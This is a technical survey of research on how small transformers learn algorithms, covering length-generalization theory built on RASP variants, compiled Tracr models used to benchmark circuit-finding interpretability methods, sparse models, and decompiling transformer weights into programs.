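Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to read 16 numbers and a separator, then write the running sums modulo 17 (their remainders after division by 17). The model has one layer with a single head of linear attention (no softmax), an MLP and layer normalization.

For a long time the loss barely falls, and the model gets only the first output right, which is a copy of the first input. It fills the other positions with a few repeated tokens. The vectors at different output positions also come to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.8. Then the loss suddenly drops, and the model learns the whole task.

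After the drop, the attention map shows that the model uses two tokens for each output: the matching input and the previous output.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Previous output | – | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 14 | 22 | 17 |
| Output | 5 | 14 | 5 | 0 |

This works because the model's outputs become part of its input. When the model is about to write an output, the current token is the previous output, which sums up all the earlier inputs. The one missing input is always 16 places back, so a shift by 16 can fetch it. The MLP then adds two numbers and subtracts 17 at most once. During training, the context contains the correct previous outputs, so the model can learn this rule even while its own answers are wrong.

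Averaging or summing the whole prefix is a different algorithm. The head would have to attend to one more input at every step. Without softmax, the head could produce the exact total, but 16 numbers below 17 can add up to 256, so the MLP would have to reduce a much wider range of totals. The puzzle model for the sign of a running sum, which never receives its own answers as input, learned to average.

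Gopalani and Hu studied the cause of the plateau mainly in a simpler task, in which the model adds each number to the one before it. The share of attention on the right positions rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of this rise came before the loss dropped. The model learned faster when they multiplied the attention weights at the right positions by 10 from the start of training, and more slowly when they multiplied them by 0.2 or 0.5.

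They also took the embeddings and the query and key matrices from a trained model, froze them, and retrained the rest from random weights, and the plateau disappeared. Starting with a trained MLP instead made little difference. The slowest part for gradient descent to learn was this attention pattern, which a person could write down immediately.

### Three constructions for one task

*Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention* (Shin and Matzinger, 2025) compares three handwritten constructions for the same task with what training finds. The input is a sequence of 50 categories, each numbered from 1 to 10. At each position, the model must output the entry for the previous and current categories in a 10 × 10 table of random numbers.

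| Construction | What the scores compare | Where the weights store the table | What the MLP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | positions | MLP | recognizes the pair of categories |
| Second | categories | attention scores | keeps the entry for the previous position |
| Third | positions | value map | keeps the entry for the current category |

In the first construction, a head copies the previous category's one-hot vector to the current position and multiplies it by 2, so that the pair (1, 3) differs from (3, 1). The MLP has one hidden unit for each of the 100 pairs.

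The second uses attention without softmax, so the scores can contain the answer directly. The score between any two positions is the table entry for their categories. The head writes these entries to separate coordinates, one per position, and the MLP keeps only one.

In the third, the head attends to the previous position, and the value map turns that position's category into all ten table entries that could be the answer. For example, if the previous category is 1 and the current one is 3, the head writes the first row of the table and the MLP keeps the third entry. The MLP uses the same kind of ReLU selection as the two-head shift.

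Shin and Matzinger show that the second and third constructions always give the same output, so testing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. Someone who inspected only the attention scores would find the lookup table in the second construction but just a shift in the third.

They then trained a model that could represent all three. In three versions, an extra loss pushed the model toward one of the constructions, and the fourth had no such loss. The versions pushed toward the first and third constructions had much smaller errors than the one pushed toward the second. The version without the extra loss did best, and Shin and Matzinger conclude that it combined the second and third constructions. They didn't remove either part to see how much it contributed.

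Gradient descent can also stop before it reaches any construction. Without softmax, a head multiplies its scores by its values. If both are zero, changing only one of them leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and training can't start. Shin and Matzinger calculated where the gradient is zero in simplified versions of the model and found only degenerate cases of this kind. They added layer normalization to avoid them.

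### Short programs and longer inputs

A program may help predict how a trained model behaves even if the model doesn't run it. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers tend to work on inputs longer than those in training if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on longer inputs. RASP-L programs use only small whole numbers, and they can compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions.

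| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | yes | trained up to length 60, nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Most frequent token | yes | trained up to length 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying tokens that are all different | yes | trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | yes | trained up to length 35, strong at 50 |
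| Copying tokens that repeat | no | fails |
| Addition | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

Induction explains the difference between the two copying tasks. Induction is enough to copy `a c d b`, where each token has only one successor. In `a b a a b`, `a` can be followed by either `a` or `b`, so the model has to keep track of its position in the sequence.

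Seven tasks are not many, and the researchers chose them. Better evidence comes from changing a task so that a short program can solve it. For addition, Zhou and colleagues put a letter in front of each digit and reversed the answer, so 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9. The model can match digits by their letters, and the reversed order lets it work out each column before the one that receives its carry. Most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry passed through every column.

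With the answer in the usual order, the letters helped only when carries were short. The models learned to handle long carries once the training data contained enough of them, as the condition about varied data predicts. For parity, Zhou and colleagues had the model write the running parity after each 1, so it could again build on its own previous output. Most models trained on inputs longer than 35 generalized to length 50. But writing out intermediate steps made the results worse for finding the most frequent token, because the steps themselves require a longer program.

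*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the conjecture into a theorem about a more precisely defined language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far that meet some condition, then adds, subtracts and compares such counts. The extended version also allows local relations, such as "the previous position," and periodic ones, such as "every second position."

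The theorem assumes an idealized form of training, which picks a transformer close to the simplest of all those that are correct up to length n/2. Simplicity is measured by the number of layers and heads, the precision and the size of the weights. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n, once n is large enough. This is because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one eventually makes a mistake on a training input. But gradient descent doesn't search for the simplest solution, and the theorem doesn't give the value of n at which the guarantee begins.

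Huang and colleagues trained models on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. The results matched the prediction on 8 algorithmic tasks and on 17 formal languages, where the model has to predict which symbols may come next. Thirteen of the languages have a C-RASP program, and the models generalized on these but failed on the other four. Huang and colleagues tried different training settings until one did well on lengths below 100, so a success shows only that some setting generalizes.

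*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as highly predictive in later experiments too. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls it the most predictive theory known, but notes that no general procedure can calculate how long the training inputs need to be, and that a restricted form of parity fails to generalize even in small cases.

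### First and last occurrences

C-RASP predicts that finding the last occurrence of a token is much harder to learn than finding the first, although the hand-written heads for the two tasks are almost the same. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) consider a model that must find a given token and output the token next to it. They prove that C-RASP has a program for this task if the model must use the token's first occurrence, but not if it must use the last.

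The first copy is easy to mark by counting, because it has no earlier copies. This method doesn't work for the last copy, because the causal mask hides later tokens from it. The hand-written head instead scores the copies by position, but its weights depend on the maximum input length. It therefore shows that a transformer can find the last occurrence up to that length, but not that training on short inputs would produce a head that works on longer ones.

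One of the languages Huang and colleagues tested is a simple version of the harder task. The strings consist of a, b and e, and the question is whether the last letter other than e is b. Models trained on short strings failed on longer ones.

For large pretrained language models, the prediction is less reliable. Veitsman and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 a few examples in the prompt and tested them on strings of 10 to 50 tokens. The models did poorly with both the first and the last occurrence. They were better at retrieving the token to the right of a match than the one to the left, although the two are equally hard in C-RASP. Fine-tuning removed this difference in the cases where the theory guarantees generalization.

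The same models almost perfectly copied strings with repeated tokens, a task that has no C-RASP program. However, they made errors when copying about 500 tokens of scrambled placeholder text. Most of these errors began at tokens that were followed by different tokens at different points in the text, where simple induction is not enough.

### Attention on much longer inputs

Neither theory accounts for how softmax spreads attention over longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues allow infinite weights, which turn softmax into hard attention. Huang and colleagues multiply every score by the logarithm of the input length, so the score gap grows at the rate needed to keep attention concentrated. A standard transformer doesn't scale its scores this way.

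The experiments hardly test this problem. To keep attention equally sharp when the input grows from 50 to 150 tokens, the score gap has to increase by only ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap in trained heads may well already exceed what they need by that much. Growing from 50 to 10,000 tokens would require an increase of 5.3. The sorting models of Zhou and colleagues have to find a minimum at each step, but going from length 35 to 50 requires the gap to increase by only 0.36.

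In the maximum-finding model that Gross and colleagues analyzed, attention scores rise with the size of the number barely steeply enough for the hardest lists of four, in which the other three numbers are all one below the maximum. A head with the same slope and perfect copying would get such a list wrong if it had five numbers. With 100 numbers, the maximum would get only 3.4% of the attention.

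Long lists don't always cause this error. If a list contains every number from 0 to 63 equally often, the copies of the maximum together get 71% of the attention, however long the list is. The answer is therefore still right, even when each copy gets very little. A test on random lists could miss the failure.

### Whether constructions mislead

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a short RASP program doesn't mean a transformer will learn the task easily. A small transformer might learn the solution by chance, but a large one probably starts with a chaotic mixture of many computations, and training then strengthens a useful one. A researcher who knows a construction may also expect to find it in a trained model and overlook what the model does instead. The experiments support this concern, since training often produced different attention patterns, a shallower sort or a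 mixture of two constructions.

Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the objection by claiming only that RASP-L predicts which tasks a transformer will learn, not that the trained weights will resemble those of the compiled program. The prediction can be right even if the weights differ. For example, the double-histogram models trained only on answers reached high accuracy at the size the program predicted, but with different attention patterns.

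Claims about a model's mechanism need their own tests, and constructions can help in designing them. For the running sum modulo 17, one could change the second output in the example from 14 to 15 and let the model continue. If the model adds each input to its previous output, the third output becomes 6 instead of 5, and every later output is also off by one. If it adds up the original inputs each time, the later outputs stay the same.

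## Using models with a known algorithm to test interpretability methods

Researchers interpreting a trained model have no known correct explanation to compare theirs with. Their explanation may predict every output they check even though the model computes those outputs differently. Lindner and colleagues mention that later work had to revise the standard explanation of induction heads, even for small attention-only transformers.

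The usual checks can also disagree with each other. Researchers often look for a circuit, meaning the heads and MLPs that produce a behavior and the connections between them. To check a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and see whether the behavior survives. They can replace the ablated outputs with zeros, averages or values from another input. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of research, this choice can reverse the ranking of two circuit-finding methods.

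A compiled model runs a program that someone wrote, so researchers can check an interpretability method's results against that program. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly so that researchers could try their methods on models they already understand.

### One test, step by step

One Tracr program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. In the compiled model, the MLP in layer 1 marks every x, and a head in layer 2 averages the marks. A test model could have two layers with four heads each, where only this MLP and one of the eight heads contribute to the output. The interpretability method being tested would have to find that MLP and head.

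Many methods rely on patching, which means running the model on one input while replacing one component's output with its output on a second input.

| Input | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x a c x | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |
| a a c x | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

If the first input is x a c x and the patch comes from a a c x, patching the working head changes the last output from ½ to ¼. Patching the MLP does the same, because the head then averages the marks 0, 0, 0, 1. Patching any of the other seven heads changes nothing.

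If the second input is x c a x, all four fractions are the same as for x a c x, so patching even the working head would have no effect. Methods therefore average over many pairs of inputs.

The method ranks the ten components by their effect, and the ranking is compared with the true circuit, which is known from the program. A common score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen component of the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen component outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With two components in the circuit and eight outside it, there are 16 such pairs. If one idle head ranks above the MLP but below the working head, the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. A stricter test scores connections, such as the one from the MLP to the head, instead of components.

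### Why a pass may mean little

Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero and that its variables never overlap. A method that examines one coordinate at a time could pass every test on such models but fail on a trained model, where a variable may be spread over many coordinates. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard these tests as a minimum requirement.

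A failure is not conclusive either. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might depend on properties that only trained models have.

The simplest remedy is to rotate the compiled model's residual stream, which hides the labeled coordinates without changing the algorithm. But the variables are still perpendicular to each other, and the unused components still do nothing.

### Compressing a compiled model

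Lindner and colleagues made the variables overlap by compressing them into a smaller residual stream. A matrix assigns each original coordinate a direction in the smaller space, and every layer reads and writes through this matrix. They trained only the matrix. The loss penalized errors in the final output. It also penalized differences between the original and compressed models' outputs at each layer, which was meant to preserve the algorithm.

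The program for the fraction of x's still works with 6 coordinates instead of 14, but gets worse below that. At 8 coordinates, Lindner and colleagues looked at where the variables had gone:

- The token x, the mark for x and the final fraction mostly have dimensions of their own.
- The other letters have disappeared, since the program never needs to tell them apart.
- The position coordinates share dimensions.
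- The token x and the mark for x partly overlap, because they hold almost the same information.

Position coordinates can share dimensions because only one of them is active at a time. For example, three positions fit into a plane as three directions 120 degrees apart. Reading along the active direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −½, so the active position still has the largest value.

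For sorting, however, the compressed model's layer outputs differ from those of the compiled model, even though it sorts almost perfectly. Their average cosine similarity is only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which is each number's place in the sorted sequence. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, whereas the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

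If the compressed model stores a variable as a single number instead of a one-hot vector, the expected answer is partly wrong, and the test would penalize a method that correctly found the number and reward one that reported a one-hot vector. Lindner and colleagues consider this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also a way to study which encodings networks tend to use. Gupta and colleagues point out that compression also leaves the idle parts of the model idle.

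### Training a model to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer and use the compiled one as a guide. They start from an existing method, interchange intervention training, which assigns each working component of the compiled model to a component of the new one. During training, it patches matching components in both models and penalizes any difference between the results.

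This leaves the spare components unchecked. Suppose the compiled model computes 3x + 2. In the new model, the matching component also outputs 3x + 2, but two spare components output x and −x, which cancel. For x = 2, the total is 8. Patching the matching component with its value for x = 5 gives 17, the correct output, so the training does not penalize the model. But patching the first spare component with its value for x = 5 gives 8 + 5 − 2 = 11, although patching a component outside the circuit should not change the output.

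Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they patched a spare component. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of patching gave the right result on every validation example. Each layer has up to four heads, while the compiled models usually have one or two, and each role goes to a randomly chosen head. The full collection, InterpBench, has 86 models, of which 85 follow Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit found by hand in GPT-2. The circuit completes a sentence with the name that has not been repeated.

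The new models look more like trained models than the compiled ones do. In the new model for the fraction of x's, the weights that Gupta and colleagues compared have nearly the same distribution as in an ordinarily trained model. They also applied a circuit-finding method to 11 tasks and ablated everything outside the circuits it found. After ablation, the new models' accuracy correlated more strongly with that of ordinarily trained models than the compiled models' accuracy did.

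A model trained to follow a known algorithm may still depend on components outside the intended circuit. When Gupta and colleagues replaced those components' outputs with averages, the results did not change, but replacing them with zeros (zero ablation) did affect the results. This is probably because the training only stops the components from passing on information about the input. They can still write a constant vector that the rest of the model needs, and zero ablation removes it. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

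The key also specifies only which head or MLP does which job, not how its weights do it. A head could store a target position as a one-hot vector or as a number and still match the key. InterpBench can therefore test whether a method finds the right head, but not whether someone has read its W_Q and W_K correctly.

### How circuit-finding methods score

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main models and scored them by how well they ranked connections.

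| Method | How it estimates what matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Patches connections and removes those with the smallest effect | Best, or tied for best |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Uses gradients at 10 points between two inputs | No significant difference from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing of connections | Trains a mask over the connections | Significantly worse than ACDC |
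| Subnetwork probing of components | Trains a mask over heads and MLPs | Significantly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004) |
| Attribution patching | Uses the gradient at one point | Poor |

A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen component probing score about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. An earlier comparison, which graded the two methods mostly against circuits that people had found by hand, showed no clear difference. This is a good reason to test interpretability methods on models whose algorithm is known.

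Gupta and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients are as good as ACDC on these tasks, but the lack of a significant difference across only sixteen models doesn't prove that. On one program, ACDC did worse than every other method except plain attribution patching.

The poor result for attribution patching may be due more to the benchmark than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that their models have very small gradients, possibly because they trained the models until every patch gave the right result. A component can have a large effect even where its gradient is small. Suppose its output is σ(x), the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and x changes from −10 to 10 between the two inputs. The output changes from almost 0 to almost 1, but the slope at x = −10 is only 0.000045, so multiplying that slope by the change in x gives an estimate of 0.0009. Using the average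 slope over ten evenly spaced points instead gives 0.998.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on such small models won't work on large ones. That doesn't follow if the small gradients come from this particular way of training, because attribution patching could do better on ordinary models with larger gradients. Integrated gradients also do well on another benchmark, MIB, where *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a version of them has the best average.

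*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a model to locate circuits. InterpBench has too few distinct pairs of model and task for this, so the researchers added more. They use 25 cases for cross-validation and hold out 16 for the final test, keeping related cases together. They know of no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so the test cases still have to come from models built to implement a known circuit.

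### Making trained models sparse

Compression and guided training make known models look more like trained ones. Researchers could also try to make trained models look more like compiled ones by forcing most of their weights to zero during training. If that works, it matters less that compiled models are tidy, because the models researchers want to understand are tidy too.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how readable the remaining weights are. They set one weight to zero, found the words in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the current token is a number between 200 and 299."

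To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.0002, it recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.0009, it recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, so the rule meets the score requirement.

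| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raises the share of readable weights about sixfold, but roughly nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights still don't count as readable.

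The test covers only weights in MLPs, so it provides no evidence about attention heads. A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Sparse training makes these models easier to read, but nobody knows their true algorithm, so there is nothing to check an interpretation against. Sparse training also doesn't help interpret the dense models already in use.

### Translating compiled weights back into programs

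Recovering the whole program from the weights is a more ambitious goal than finding the right heads. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to do this. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each with Tracr. Their decompiler takes the weight matrices as input, one per token, and outputs the program. The table shows its results on 1,000 new programs.

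| Result | Given the correct program so far | Continuing its own program |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Same outputs as the original program | 41% | 73% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |

The second column is the realistic case, since nobody has the correct program when decompiling an unknown model. The 73% are programs that give the same outputs as the original. Another 18% run but give different outputs, and 9% don't compile.

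Programs can give the same outputs without using the same algorithm. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% agreed with at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% were exact duplicates. Some differences are harmless. In one case, the decompiler replaced the absolute value of a count with a rule that turns negative numbers into 0, which has no effect because counts are never negative. Other differences can mean that the algorithm is different, so the share of algorithms that the decompiler recovered correctly is somewhere between 26% and 73%.

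Thurnherr and Riesen report results by program accuracy, not by task, so it isn't clear which algorithms are hard for the decompiler. The training data has no programs with more than two steps that combine two variables at the same position. As they describe it, their filter also removes programs that average numbers over several positions, which would exclude the program for the fraction of x's.

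The realism objection is especially serious here because the decompiler was trained only on Tracr's weights. Rotating the residual stream would change nearly every matrix the decompiler takes as input without changing the algorithm. Thurnherr and Riesen also expect trained weights to be a problem because, unlike Tracr's, they are dense and unstructured. Their decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it can decompile.

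### Training a transformer that converts to code

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid messy weights by changing the architecture. The residual stream in their Discrete Transformer is a list of separate numbers, and each layer appends new numbers instead of changing the old ones. Each head copies one number from one position, and small MLPs then usually combine two numbers each. The choices of numbers and positions are soft early in training and gradually harden until each head attends to a single position.

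Zhang and colleagues turn the trained model into code in two steps. They first test whether each head attends to the position a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a window. They then use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to describe each small MLP. For the parity of the last two bits, the raw code has many coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

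The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, including addition, parity and the maximum of two neighbors. On the other four, the accuracy was:

| Task | Extracted program | Earlier method for recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | not perfect |
| Division by 3 | 0.67 | not perfect |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | not perfect |

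The programs also had small errors on five tasks with decimals, which the earlier method can't handle. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that have no simple formula, such as recognizing palindromes, so the success rate applies only to tasks that suit the method.

A model's architecture influences which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of two neighboring numbers, x and y, the model normally used an MLP to compute y + ReLU(x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, a head learned to attend to the larger number and copy it, as the hand-written maximum head does.

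The Discrete Transformer can't average over positions because each head copies from only one. A running mean or a count over the whole input may therefore need more layers as the input grows, whereas ordinary attention can compute the mean in one layer. The method also can't be used to interpret a standard transformer that has already been trained.

### Rewriting ordinary transformers as programs

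In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use small, ordinarily trained models in the style of GPT-2, with MLPs and layer normalization. They translate these models into a version of RASP in which `select` produces scores and `aggregate` applies softmax to them.

The first step rewrites the model without simplifying it. As in the path expansion of the 2021 framework for transformer circuits, every path through the heads becomes a separate variable. Each score table in the first layer compares tokens or positions directly, so rotating the residual stream doesn't change it. The rewrite is exact if layer normalization always divides by the same number. Huang and colleagues replace the division with a fixed scale and check that the model still behaves the same.

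For models that find the most frequent token, the resulting program has 56 lines if the model has one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines if it has four such layers. The second step removes every line that hardly affects the output and replaces the remaining matrices with simple rules where possible, such as "the key equals the query." Both programs shrink to the same three lines, which attend equally to all tokens, use each token's share as its logit, and output the token with the largest logit.

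Huang and colleagues consider a translation successful if, for at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same predictions as the model at every position that counted in training.

| Tasks | Models that work on longer inputs | Translated | Models that fail on longer inputs | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Several of the recovered programs closely match hand-written constructions. The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is the two-layer induction algorithm. In the sorting program, a head attends most strongly to the smallest number above the current one, as in the hand-written version. But its attention is spread over several numbers, and an MLP then turns it into a clear choice.

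A program for nested brackets uses BOS in the same way as the running sum. It checks whether another bracket may open, with a limit of four open at once. After BOS, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, equal attention gives BOS a share of ¼, opening brackets ½ and closing brackets ¼. The opening share exceeds the closing share by ¼, which equals the share of BOS, so one bracket is open. An MLP allows another opening bracket as long as this difference is less than four times the share of BOS.

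Huang and colleagues argue that models which work on inputs longer than those in training often run short programs, and that the other models probably rely on more tangled mechanisms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models that fail on longer inputs, because a program has to match its model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, three times the longest training inputs, and so has to reproduce the model's mistakes. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at training lengths, they could translate some of these models into programs, but not all.

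A failed translation also doesn't prove that a model has no short program. The method failed on 5 of the 14 formal languages where the models worked on longer inputs. It succeeded for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not for 3, because fixing the scale of layer normalization changed that model's behavior. The depth-3 model probably has a short program too, since the models for the other three depths do.

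A successful translation is strong evidence about a model's behavior, because the program is a simplified version of the model itself rather than a guess fitted to its outputs. But pruning can remove a backup mechanism that the model uses on the inputs where the program and model disagree, which may be up to 10% of inputs. These models have no known algorithm to compare the program with, so the match in predictions can't show whether pruning has removed such a mechanism.
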